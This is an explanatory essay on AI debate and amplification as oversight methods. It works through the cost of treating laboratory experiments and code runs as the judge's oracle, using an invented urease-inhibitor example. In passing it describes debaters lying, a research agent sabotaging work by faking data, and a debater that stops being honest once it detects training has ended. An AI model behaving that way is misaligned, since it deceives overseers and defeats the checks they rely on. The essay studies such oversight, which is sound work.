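# Physical experiments as costly checks in AI debate and amplification

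## What a judge buys when it pays for an experiment

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that is too long or too technical for their supervisors to check directly. Debate and amplification are two proposed methods. In both, a weak overseer uses strong AI systems to break a hard question into claims small enough to check individually. In most of the theory behind these methods, a person does this last check by reading something and forming an opinion. But some claims have to be checked by running a laboratory experiment or a program, which costs money and takes time.

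In an invented example, an AI system claims that a certain compound blocks urease, the enzyme soil bacteria use to turn urea fertiliser into ammonia. Farmers would like to block it because the ammonia drifts off the field and takes the nitrogen with it. The system supports its claim with twelve smaller ones, including that the vial holds what its label says, that a published study of a close chemical relative used a sound method, that a simulation shows the molecule fitting the enzyme's active site, and that at a stated dose the enzyme runs at under a tenth of its normal speed. Another is about how much ammonia rises from a treated plot. For simplicity, we assume that the main claim fails if any of the twelve is false. The judge, human or machine, has to accept or reject the main claim.

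### Two ways of getting to a small claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems, called debaters. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Complexity theorists call the debaters provers and the judge a verifier. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training the debaters against each other should push both towards honesty.

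The judge has little to check because the game follows one line of argument. A debater who doubts the urease claim attacks whichever of the twelve supporting claims it thinks is weakest. The defender splits that claim into smaller ones, and the two repeat this until they reach a leaf claim, which a single direct check can settle.

In amplification, a human splits the question into subquestions, copies of an AI assistant answer them, and the human combines the answers. Developers then train the assistant on the combined result, so that it starts the next round stronger. Irving and colleagues regard debate and amplification as closely related, since adversarial games of polynomial length and recursion of polynomial depth define the same class of problems, PSPACE (those solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question). The methods still differ in practice for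 a judge who can afford only one assay, because an opponent in debate has a strong incentive to point out the weakest leaf. Nobody has that job in plain amplification, although Irving and colleagues suggest training the module that asks the subquestions to do it.

### The coin

One example in the 2018 paper is a debate about how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until the range holds a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. This last step is arithmetic, so the judge can do it without learning anything new about the world.

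Narrowed in the same way, the urease dispute might come down to the claim that, in a particular well at a particular dose, the enzyme ran at less than a tenth of its normal speed. Decomposition makes this claim easy for a human judge to understand, as a leaf should be, but it doesn't supply the measurement the judge needs to know whether the claim is true.

Irving and colleagues recognized this difficulty. For questions too big to show to a judge, such as one about a 10-gigapixel photograph of the sky, they propose that the debaters reveal small pieces of the picture. They add that this works only if the debaters cannot fake the pieces. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin, because Bob can match any argument Alice makes for heads with one for tails. More skilful debaters would only make better speeches on both sides.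 Debaters have more to work with in chemistry, where the shape of a molecule and the behaviour of its relatives are real evidence, and good argument might move a sensible judge from 50% to 80% confidence. The remaining doubt is about an event that may not have happened yet, and somebody has to pay to make it happen.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues gives an idea of how much a few true facts help a judge. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a handful of pixels from a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose misleadingly but could not fake. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six, and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. The lies that succeeded clustered on the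 digits 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues suspect this is because debaters could reveal only pixels with some ink in them. The natural way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the honest debater could not use that test.

### Reading the oracle as a laboratory

Theorists represent the check at the leaf as an oracle, a black box that answers a query in one step and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define it as a function that takes a string of bits and returns one bit or, in the random version, an independent random bit each time. They mostly discuss it as human judgment, but their definition also covers any other black-box feedback from outside, such as search results, observations from a camera or sensor, and the outputs of API calls (requests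 that one program sends to another). Where they let the answers be random, they also include "responses from nature".

So an experiment, meaning any paid query to the world, already fits the definition. A theorem that bounds the number of human queries a judge must make can also be read as bounding the number of assays it must buy, and under the right assumptions that number can be very small.

An oracle query can stand for a physical experiment because the proofs don't depend on how the oracle produces its answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the technical term: a proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold with respect to any oracle. Such guarantees also hold when the oracle is a laboratory experiment. The paper mentions human judgment and an external database as possible oracles, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi,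 2026) mentions the web. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the best-known theorems about a weak verifier checking one powerful prover become false once the computation can query an oracle, which is why they make two provers compete. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) remarks that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black-box oracle, and it does the same.

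### Where the reading strains

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the judge's queries, each of which takes a single step in their model, but real experiments differ in price. The judge's query budget, meaning the number of experiments or the total spending it can afford on one question, might cover a hundred code runs or a small part of one field season. A protocol that minimizes the number of queries could easily require the most expensive one. Delay also matters. The judge waits only once if it runs a single test after the debaters have argued, but the waits add up if each test depends on the result of the one before.

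A judge can also ask an oracle the same question any number of times, while each run of an assay uses up enzyme and compound. The chemist can usually make more, but the new batch will differ slightly from the old one, so the repeated assay tests something slightly different.

The random oracle in the theorems makes random errors, or noise, which average out over repeated runs. Laboratory experiments also suffer from bias, which is error that repeats in every run. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes this distinction for human judges. An overseer can overcome noise with enough sampling, but has to ask different questions to get around systematic error. Likewise, a compound that clumps together and drags any protein out of solution will look like a urease blocker in every well, so repeating the test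 won't expose the mistake, but testing the compound on an unrelated enzyme would. The post also warns that trained debaters might steer queries into an unusual region where the oracle is wrong, in which case a low error rate on ordinary questions would not be reassuring. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem what debate can verify when the oracle answers some subset of queries wrongly.

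The theoretical model assumes that the debaters can query the oracle too, and this is the assumption that transfers worst to physical experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this access represents a pretrained model's ability to predict what a rater would say, because it has absorbed so much human opinion, so only the judge's queries use human time. That is at least plausible for human opinion, though they concede it may credit the systems with too much. But if a molecule was first made last week, no text contains its assay result. The debaters can either guess the result or run the assay themselves, which costs money just as the judge's queries do.

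On one point the physical test is the better oracle. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe, and that debaters would learn to exploit it. No speech changes the reading on an instrument. (Whoever prepares the sample can change it, of course.)

How badly the reading strains depends on the kind of experiment. For the urease claim, three typical ones compare roughly like this:

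| | Code run: repeating the simulation | Assay: enzyme speed at the stated dose | Field measurement: ammonia over a treated plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and delay | Usually small, minutes or hours; a very large run can cost more than the assay | Materials and a technician's time, days | Land, sensors and staff, a growing season |
| What the test uses up | Computing time | Some compound and some enzyme | The season; that plot in that weather will not come back |
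| What repeated runs share | With the same inputs, everything, including any bug | Batch, instrument and method | Soil, weather and the placing of the sensors |
| Whether debaters know the result beforehand | Yes, if they run the code first | Only if someone has already run the assay | Hardly ever |

Running code comes closest to the theorists' oracle. A field measurement differs so much from that oracle that a theorem about query counts does little to help the judge plan one.

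### Completeness and soundness, with numbers

A judge certifies a claim by accepting it under a rule with a stated bound on the chance of accepting a false one. Completeness is how often the judge accepts a true claim when its defender argues honestly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness is how rarely the judge accepts a false claim when the opponent argues honestly, whatever the defender does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write these as probabilities of acceptance, *c* for true claims and *s* for false ones, so a lower *s* means better soundness. They require *c* to be above one half and *s* below it.

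Suppose that all twelve urease claims are testable, that the instruments never err, and that in the bad case exactly one claim is false. A judge with no guidance tests some of the claims at random and accepts if they all pass. If all twelve are true, the judge always accepts, so *c* is 1. If one is false, a judge who runs a single test accepts unless it happens to pick that claim, so *s* is 11/12, which is too high to be useful. To bring *s* down to 1/3, the bound that Guan and colleagues prove for their own protocol, the judge must test eight of the twelve. If an opponent knows which claim is false and identifies it, the judge needs only one test to bring *s* down to 0.

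Now suppose the assay reads correctly only nine times in ten. With the knowing opponent and a single test, *c* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1. With the same assay and an opponent who doesn't know which supporting claim is false and can only point at random, a false claim survives if the test lands on a true supporting claim and reads correctly, or lands on the false one and misreads. The probability of this is 11/12 × 0.9 + 1/12 × 0.1, or about 0.83, so the judge would accept true claims 90% of the time and false ones 83% of the time.

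(Repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s* only if *c* lies above one half, *s* lies below it and the errors are independent. With the knowing opponent that works. With the guessing one both numbers lie above one half, so a majority vote pushes both towards 1.)

The bound *s* limits how often the judge accepts a false claim, but the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many false claims the judge hears. If a judge with *c* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.1 hears a thousand claims, of which a hundred are true, it accepts 90 of the true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones, so half of the claims it accepts are false. The bound also depends on the honest opponent, and Guan and colleagues object to debate because the judge must therefore assume that one of two powerful systems is truthful when it may not know whether it can trust either.

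Those examples made the judge's task easier in three ways. The judge could afford the tests it needed, its instrument made only independent errors with no bias, and all twelve claims were testable, meaning that some affordable experiment could confirm or refute each one. A real judge may have too small a budget, measurements with both noise and bias, or too little control over what it can test. Lack of control is the least familiar of these problems. The defender writes the supporting claims, so it can make the case depend mainly on claims that no affordable experiment can test. It can also hold the only sample.

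### Research questions in an offline datacentre

AI research itself raises questions of this kind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent inside a company will not sabotage the work, for instance by faking data. Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. Debate training is meant to keep the agent honest as it works on conceptual and empirical questions. One of their examples amounts to improving a training method until knocking out one part of a network makes the model forget one subject. Someone has to train the networks and measure what they forget, because argument alone can't settle whether the method works.

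Buhl and colleagues expect such a task to take 5 to 15 days of human labour at 2025 levels, "setting aside the compute time needed to run experiments". The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It uses the machines there however it likes and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. These limits cap the total cost, but Buhl and colleagues don't estimate the cost of any single experiment or set a budget for a judge who would like to repeat one.

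The agent under examination also controls the experiments. Debates check its actions and, more extensively, its final paper. They are meant to approximate a procedure with simulated human judges at its leaves, and those judges assess claims about results. If the agent has invented a table of measurements, it is the only party that knows what was actually measured. The sketch does leave room for a better check. In the discussion under the forum version, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the team notes in a reply that the components of such a procedure can include conventional software as well as people. A leaf could then be a rerun of the agent's own training code, which would take as much of the datacentre's twelve hours as the original run did.

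## When both debaters know the results, one measurement can decide

Rerunning twelve hours of training to check one table would use up a small budget. A judge can avoid most of that work if a second AI system already knows what the rerun would show. The second system names the entry it believes is false, and the judge checks only that entry. In principle, the judge may not need to run even that check, because a debater who expects an opponent to catch a false entry has no reason to write one.

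### An unspent pixel

Irving and colleagues describe a three-person game that works this way. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters argue in ordinary language about which animal it is, and can draw rectangles on a blank background to show the judge which part of the picture they mean. Each debater can also reveal one pixel of the photograph during the game, and cannot fake its colour. Since people may be inclined to tell the truth, Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random, so that one debater has to lie.

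One pixel is very little evidence about whether a photograph shows a cat. But the debaters can also talk about pixels they don't reveal, which they could not do in the game with handwritten digits. Suppose Alice is arguing for the cat and states that a certain pixel is green. Bob can see the photograph, so he knows whether she is right. If the pixel is brown, he can reveal it, which exposes Alice's lie and wins him the game. If it is green, revealing it would only confirm what she said. So as long as Bob wants to win, he reveals the pixel only when Alice has lied about it. The judge can therefore conclude that a pixel Bob leaves covered is green, and Irving and colleagues treat his decision not to reveal it as an admission that Alice is telling the truth.

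Alice can work this out before she speaks, so she gains nothing by lying about a pixel. If both play well, the judge could learn the colours of a thousand pixels from Alice's description without seeing any of them. Bob's ability to reveal one pixel is enough to deter lies about all thousand, because a single proven lie loses the game. But if he used his reveal early and the game went on, Alice could describe the remaining pixels however she liked. A rule that the first reveal decides the game would prevent this.

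Irving and colleagues give an example in which Alice, the honest debater, says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob can't concede that it is an eye, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green spot is a blade of it. Revealing the pixel now would be useless, because both debaters say it is green. Alice replies that a blade of grass would be longer than an eye, so there should be more green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle that she draws. Bob then has to explain why there isn't, or claim a green pixel that does not exist. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel and Bob has no plausible answer left. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins. Most of the effort goes into finding a pixel whose colour would differ between the two stories.

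The judge's conclusion from Bob's silence depends on Bob seeing the photograph. If he couldn't, he might leave the pixel covered because he didn't know its colour. The conclusion also fails if Bob doesn't mind losing, or if the judge excuses a proven lie as a slip. Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it informally. They found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play, but they published no win rates and left formal experiments to later work. So the game is better as an illustration of the reasoning than as evidence about how well people judge.

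The same reasoning applies to Alice's claim that urease runs at 8% of its normal speed at the stated dose. Bob may order one assay, and he does so if he knows that the true figure is 30%. If he knows that 8% is correct, he doesn't, and the judge can accept the figure without an assay.

### Naming the false step

A scientific conclusion usually depends on a long chain of readings and calculations, any of which could be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that one check can still be enough. They consider a question that an agreed procedure would answer in *T* steps. Most steps are ordinary calculation, but some query the oracle, which here means running an experiment. The transcript lists what each step produced, ending with the answer. In the simplest version of the theorem, the oracle is deterministic, so the same experiment always gives the same result.

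Alice claims that the answer is yes and Bob disputes it. The protocol then has three stages:

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript.
2. Bob names one step that he says is false, along with the earlier entries that this step used.
3. The judge reads those entries and carries out that one step. If the result matches what Alice wrote, she wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

If the true answer is yes, Alice can write the true transcript, which passes the check whichever step Bob names. If the true answer is no, Alice's transcript must still end in yes, so it differs from the true one somewhere. The entries before the first difference are all true, so carrying out the next step properly would have produced the true entry instead of Alice's. Bob can find this step by running the procedure himself and comparing the two transcripts. When he names it, Alice's entry fails the judge's check and she loses.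 The honest debater wins every time, so completeness *c* is 1 and soundness *s* is 0.

Bob has to name the step that introduced the error, because later steps may be correct given the false entry. Suppose that step 40 of the urease transcript records an enzyme speed of 8% when the assay would give 30%. The next sixty steps average the figures, compare them with a threshold and lead to the conclusion that the compound works. If Bob objects to the conclusion at step 100, the judge will see that it follows from step 99 and rule for Alice. If he objects to step 40, the judge will run the assay and rule for Bob.

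The formal statement, Theorem 5.3, allows the judge a constant number of oracle queries, meaning a number that does not grow with *T*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the judge in their proof carries out a single step, "possibly making one query". That query is an experiment, which the judge runs only if Bob disputes a reading. If he disputes a calculation, the judge redoes it instead.

They call this debate with cross-examination, because their definition lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and lets everyone question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A lie should be harder to maintain when independent copies have to give consistent answers. A developer can easily arrange this with language models by running several copies of the same model, or by removing the earlier messages from its context before asking the next question.

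Theorem 5.1 covers debates without cross-examination, in which the judge has to read everything. Alice gives the complete state of the computation at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. They keep halving, as in the debate about counting primes, until one step is left for the judge to check. This takes twenty rounds for a procedure of about a million steps. The judge still needs at most one experiment, but also has to check that each state Alice gave is valid. If each state is 10,000 bits, the judge has to read 200,000 bits across the twenty rounds. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the entries used by that one step.

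Earlier theory about debate allowed both sides unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win. In the newer protocols, if answering the question takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only a little more, on the order of *T* log *T*, to win the debate, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

In Theorem 7.1, the procedure need not be fixed in advance. Alice proposes a plan and justifies each part of it in writing, and the procedure then consists of checking the plan and carrying it out. For the urease claim, this would let Bob object to an assay's design as well as its reading. However, the theorem covers only arguments that careful people could have checked in full with enough time and, when it is applied to experiments, enough assays. It reduces the judge's work in checking those arguments.

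Like the pixel game, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues treats a lack of objection as a reason to trust a claim. During training, human raters answer the judge's queries. After deployment, the debate still runs, but without human raters, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If the queries were experiments, developers would need a laboratory only during training, which is attractive but makes the possibility of a check a weaker deterrent. A debater that can detect that training is over no longer faces experimental checks, so its honesty depends on how well the training worked.

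### Running the code

The slides from the 2024 conference talk on the paper give an example in which the experiment is running code. The debater on the left of the slide claims to be able to reverse the one-way hash function that Bitcoin relies on. A hash function turns any input into a short string of bits, and "one-way" means nobody should be able to work back from the string to an input. The debater on the right calls this a lie and says the other could not even describe the algorithm. The left debater answers that the core idea is to "flummox the quantum primes through centriphylation".

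These words are nonsense, but a judge without the right training might not know that. Right objects that centriphylation fails 5% of the time, without trying to explain why the words are nonsense. Since the attack would need thousands of runs, Right argues, its chance of success is close to zero. (If each run works 95% of the time, the chance that a thousand runs all work is about 5 in 10²³.) Left replies that its own version works 100% of the time. That claim is much easier to refute, because a single failure would disprove it.

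Right then attaches a file of 256-bit inputs and predicts that Left's program will either fail to finish within an hour or fail on at least one input. Left supplies the code. The judge runs it and it doesn't work, so Right wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the slide to illustrate debate in general, but it is also a good model of an experiment chosen by an opponent. The judge needs a computer, an hour and a way to check the output, and doesn't have to decide whether centriphylation exists. Checking is easy because anyone can run a hash function forwards and compare the result. Right has done the difficult part by turning an argument about mathematics into a prediction with a deadline and a list of cases, and has to know enough to choose a test that Left will fail. If the program had passed, Left would have won this debate, although the judge would have learned only that the program works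 on the inputs in the file.

The exchange also includes an assurance that the code is safe to run. This separate claim matters a great deal if the program comes from an AI system the judge doesn't trust.

### Bits read and experiments run

The theorems so far leave open how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a quantity called debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits, the judge can read bits of both the input and the debaters' writing, choosing each bit based on those already read. The question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that lets the judge always reach the right answer, provided the honest debater plays well. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

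Their main tool is again cross-examination, now applied to a circuit. A circuit is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

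For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or a little over a million, the count is as follows:

| What the judge reads | Number of bits | Who or what supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Which gate Bob disputes | 20 | Bob |
| The value of that gate | 1 | Alice |
| The two bits that go into the gate | 2 | Alice, if they come from other gates; the input itself, if they do not |

The total is 23 bits, of which at most two belong to the input. If the input bits stand for measurements, the judge needs the results of at most two measurements to check a calculation with a million gates. In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim to save human reading time and do not discuss laboratories, so treating the input bits as measurements is an interpretation. Their proof holds wherever the input bits come from, as long as each bit has a fixed value that the judge can look up.

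A small change to the protocol reduces two measurements to one. Alice also writes down her claimed value for every input bit, and Bob can dispute one of those instead of a gate. If he disputes an input bit, the judge measures it. If he disputes a gate, the judge only has to compare three bits that Alice wrote. Bob now has more places to point to, so the judge reads one or two more bits but avoids a possible second experiment.

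The 2026 paper also gives a protocol that doesn't need this change and has the judge read only one input bit. The debaters start at the circuit's output and work down, and at each gate one of them points to the branch that supports its side. The judge follows these directions to one input bit and checks it. For the urease claim, an AND of twelve supporting claims fits into a tree four levels deep, so four bits of directions and one test are enough. In general, the judge reads one bit more than the circuit has levels. A circuit with a million gates might have 5,000 levels, and the judge would then read 5,001 bits instead of 23. Judges who pay for laboratory work might still prefer this protocol, since reading a few thousand bits of text costs far less than a second assay.

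The judge also has to read more than log *n* bits if the answer depends on every one of the *n* input bits. Each bit it reads has two possible values, so a judge that reads *k* bits per debate can reach fewer than 2*ᵏ* different positions across all possible debates. Those positions must include every input bit, because a bit that is never read can't affect the verdict. For a million input bits, *k* has to be at least 20. A judge that makes random choices and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log *n* − 3 bits.

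Nearly all of these bits specify where the judge should look. As the question gets bigger, Bob needs more bits to identify the disputed place, but the judge still makes only one or two measurements there. The logarithm in the theorem therefore comes from how much the judge has to read.

The number of bits is also a poor guide to what the experiments cost. One assay that measures an enzyme's speed to a tenth of a percent supplies about ten bits. Finding out whether treated fields lose less ammonia than untreated ones supplies only one bit, but it may take many plots and a whole growing season. An experimental budget has to account for the number of runs and their prices, which debate query complexity leaves out.

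The main theorem of the 2026 paper shows that the families of questions a debate can decide when the judge reads on the order of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the input. Debates of polynomial length can decide the same class when the judge may read all of them. To prove that so little reading is enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Alice also write out the judge's calculation. Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks one gate instead of doing the whole calculation. Conversely, a judge who reads only about log *n* bits can reach only polynomially many places, so its rules fit into a polynomial-size table that it can receive as advice.

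So in principle a judge loses nothing by reading very little, at least when the debaters have unlimited computing power, as they do in this paper. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, and how queries to an outside oracle should count towards the budget.

### Who paid for the other results

Both protocols depend on the debaters knowing the results, because Alice needs to know what every experiment in the transcript would show to fill it in truthfully, and Bob needs to know the same to find a false entry. In the 2023 model, they know because they can query the oracle as well. According to one sentence in the 2026 definition, the judge knows the input and the debaters don't, but the formal conditions that follow let each honest debater choose its moves based on the input. Alice needs this to write down the values of the gates.

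Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for debaters who lie about what they know. Alice may know what a rater would say and write the opposite, so the judge queries an actual person to catch her. With experiments, the honest debater must have known or predicted every result in the transcript, or paid for the experiment that produced it.

Suppose the urease case rests on 1,000 assays that cost $200 each and that nobody has run yet. A judge working without debaters would spend $200,000 to run them all. In the debate, Alice runs all 1,000 to write her transcript, Bob runs the same 1,000 to check it for false entries, and the judge runs one. Together they run 2,001 assays and spend $400,200. If Alice had to run hers anyway to discover the compound, checking her claim still takes 1,001 assays, one more than the judge would need without a debate. The cost of checking falls to $200 only if Bob also knew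 the results beforehand.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this work as long as the oracle remains a black box. Their lower bound counts the queries of the judge and an honest opponent together. Suppose a claim divides into ten smaller ones, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again, and the main claim holds only if all 1,000 of the resulting leaf claims do. For the verdict to be right at least 90% of the time, whether the main claim is true or false, the judge and the opponent must make at least 800 queries between them. If the judge makes only one, the opponent must make at least 799. Li and colleagues also point out that the 2023 protocol reduces the judge to one query on such a tree while the running time still grows with the number of leaves, which they call "infeasible in most cases".

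The opponent's knowledge is still worth obtaining if the judge has no other way to find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that when a single untrusted system defends a conclusion that depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. With a second system that already knows the answers, the judge needs to check only one.

Under the deterministic protocol, a debater can lose over one wrong prediction, so predicting the results is risky even though it looks like the least expensive way to know them. If Alice predicts each of 1,000 assay results with 99% accuracy, and her errors are independent, she should expect about ten mistakes and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making none. If Bob knows the results, he can win by naming any one mistake, even if the compound really does block urease and none of the mistakes would have changed that conclusion. The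 judge would then reject almost every true claim that depends on this many predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the question of whether the debaters could work with an oracle that is only approximately correct.

The protocols are best suited to cases where the measurements have already been made and both debaters can read the results. These might include the stored logs of a company's training runs, or sensor data that an independent laboratory collected before the dispute began. Bob can then easily check Alice's transcript against the records, and the judge needs to re-measure only the entry they disagree about.

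## Noisy measurements and the number of repeats

A judge who re-measures a disputed entry will rarely get exactly the same reading again. In the deterministic protocol, one unlucky reading can make an honest debater lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this in Theorem 6.2 of their 2023 paper. Alice states how often an experiment would give each result, rather than predicting a single result, and the judge checks her figure by repeating the experiment. The number of repeats doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does depend on how much small errors in the readings can change the conclusion. With the published constants, it is enormous even in favourable cases.

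### How small errors add up

Suppose a procedure takes 1,000 yes-or-no readings. The correct answer is always no, but each reading has a 0.1% chance of coming out as yes. The chance of at least one error is then about 63%.

How much harm this does depends on how the procedure combines the readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics for a population that has answered a yes-or-no question. The mean hardly changes, with the share of yes answers rising on average from 0 to 0.1%. The XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people answered yes and 0 otherwise, should be 0 here but comes out as 1 about 43% of the time, so it is little better than a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic, because a mistake about one person flips it.

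Their theorem therefore needs a measure of how sensitive a procedure is. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of every oracle answer by at most some amount shifts the probability of a final yes by at most *K* times that amount. Write *M* for the procedure, *O* for the real oracle and *O*′ for any other oracle. Then, for every question put to *M*:

|P[*M* outputs 1 using *O*] − P[*M* outputs 1 using *O*′]| ≤ *K* · max |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

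The maximum is over all possible queries *z*. Every *T*-step procedure satisfies this for some *K* of order *T*, and the XOR comes close to that worst case. A procedure that picks one person at random and reports their answer has *K* = 1.

For a majority vote, *K* can fall anywhere between these, depending on how evenly the readings split. If a procedure takes the majority of 1,001 readings, and each comes out as yes 90% of the time, *K* is below 2.5, because that rate would have to shift by about 40 percentage points to change the result. If the readings split almost evenly, a tiny shift can change the result, and *K* rises to about 25, or 0.8 times the square root of the number of readings.

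### A debate about probabilities

In the noisy version of the debate, Alice claims that the procedure would output yes at least two thirds of the time. Bob disputes this. If the correct answer is no, the procedure outputs yes less than a third of the time. The debaters build the transcript one entry at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries it depends on.
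2. The debaters jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob accepts the step, or stops the debate and challenges Alice's probability.
4. If Bob challenges, the judge repeats that one experiment *r* times and calculates the share of 1s. Bob wins if this share differs from Alice's figure by 1/(4*d*) or more. Otherwise Alice wins.

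If Bob never challenges, the last entry is the verdict. The number *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and *r* is 192*d*² log 100, where log is the natural logarithm. As before, the judge redoes a disputed calculation.

The joint draw stops Alice from stating honest probabilities and then writing down a lucky run of results that ends in yes. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. The draw is the fractional part of their sum, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The draw is random as long as one copy picks its number at random and the other can't react to it. The finished transcript is therefore a simulated run of the procedure, and nobody needs to have observed its results.

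Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the challenge with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and says a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. For the urease claim, Alice might say that 90% of wells would show the enzyme running at under a tenth of its normal speed, and the judge would fill wells and count how many do.

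A true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time if Alice is honest, and a false claim wins at most 2/5 of the time if Bob is honest. These bounds are far from 1 and 0 mainly because the procedure itself may be wrong up to a third of the time. Errors in Alice's probabilities that Bob and the judge miss are below 1/*d* per step, so they change the probability of winning by at most *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. Unlucky samples add 1/25 and 1/50, so the bound for a false claim is 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5. If errors are independent across debates, a majority vote over about 135 debates brings the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%.

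The judge makes O(*K*²) queries, meaning at most a constant times *K*². A judge who ignored the debaters and ran the whole procedure would make at most *T* queries, where *T* is the procedure's length. The debate therefore saves queries on long procedures only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. A majority vote on closely divided evidence fails this condition because its *K* grows in proportion to the square root of *T*. The best case is a *K* that stays constant as *T* grows.

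### Twenty million runs of one assay

The constants matter a lot if each query is an experiment. In the convenient case where *K* is 1, *d* is 150, the tolerance 1/(4*d*) is 1/600, and *r* is 192 × 150² × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. If Alice says 90%, the judge has to run the disputed assay 19.9 million times and rule against her if the share falls outside roughly 89.8% to 90.2%. That would take about 13,000 plates with 1,536 wells each.

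Hoeffding's inequality gives a useful comparison. It is a standard bound on how far an average of independent readings strays from its true value: the chance that *n* yes-or-no readings miss by *u* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nu*²). At the price of $200 per assay from the earlier example, the costs compare as follows:

| Rule | Precision | Allowed chance of a miss | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
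| Theorem 6.2 with *K* = 1 | Tolerance of 1/600 | 2% | 19.9 million | $4 billion |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 1/600 | 1% | 954,000 | $191 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.05 | 1% | 1,060 | $212,000 |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from Alice's sampling error. Even if she is honest, she may be off by up to 1/1200, so the judge's estimate must be accurate to 1/1200 to keep the difference between them under 1/600. The published proof also uses a looser inequality than Hoeffding's. Using Hoeffding's inequality with the same 2% chance of error and a precision of 1/1200, the judge would need 3.3 million runs, a sixth of the published number.

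Most of the cost comes from the precision itself, since halving the error takes four times as many runs. A judge who settles for a tolerance of 0.05 saves a fortune but loses the guarantee. By the logic of the proof, false figures of up to 0.15 per step could then go uncaught. With *K* at 1, a false claim that should win at most a third of the time might win almost half the time, before any allowance for unlucky samples. (With fewer runs, a dishonest party can also hope to pass by luck, a gamble that drug companies can take with clinical trials.)

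The urease claim is a poor candidate for this protocol. Suppose again that each assay reads correctly nine times in ten. If the judge ran each of the twelve tests once and required all to pass, a true claim would pass only 28% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority would take 36 assays and raise this to 71%, enough to meet the theorem's two-thirds requirement. This procedure has a *K* of about 5, so settling a single challenge with the published constants would take about 500 million runs. The judge would do far better to run all 36 assays. When *K* is 1, the published protocol saves the judge experiments only if the full procedure contains more than about 20 million of them.

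Each honest debater needs even more information than the judge. In the proof, a debater samples each step 192*d*² log(100*T*) times. For 1,000 assays with *K* = 1, that is about 50 million runs per assay and 50 billion in total. Without those runs, the debaters would have to predict the frequencies to within a tenth of a percentage point.

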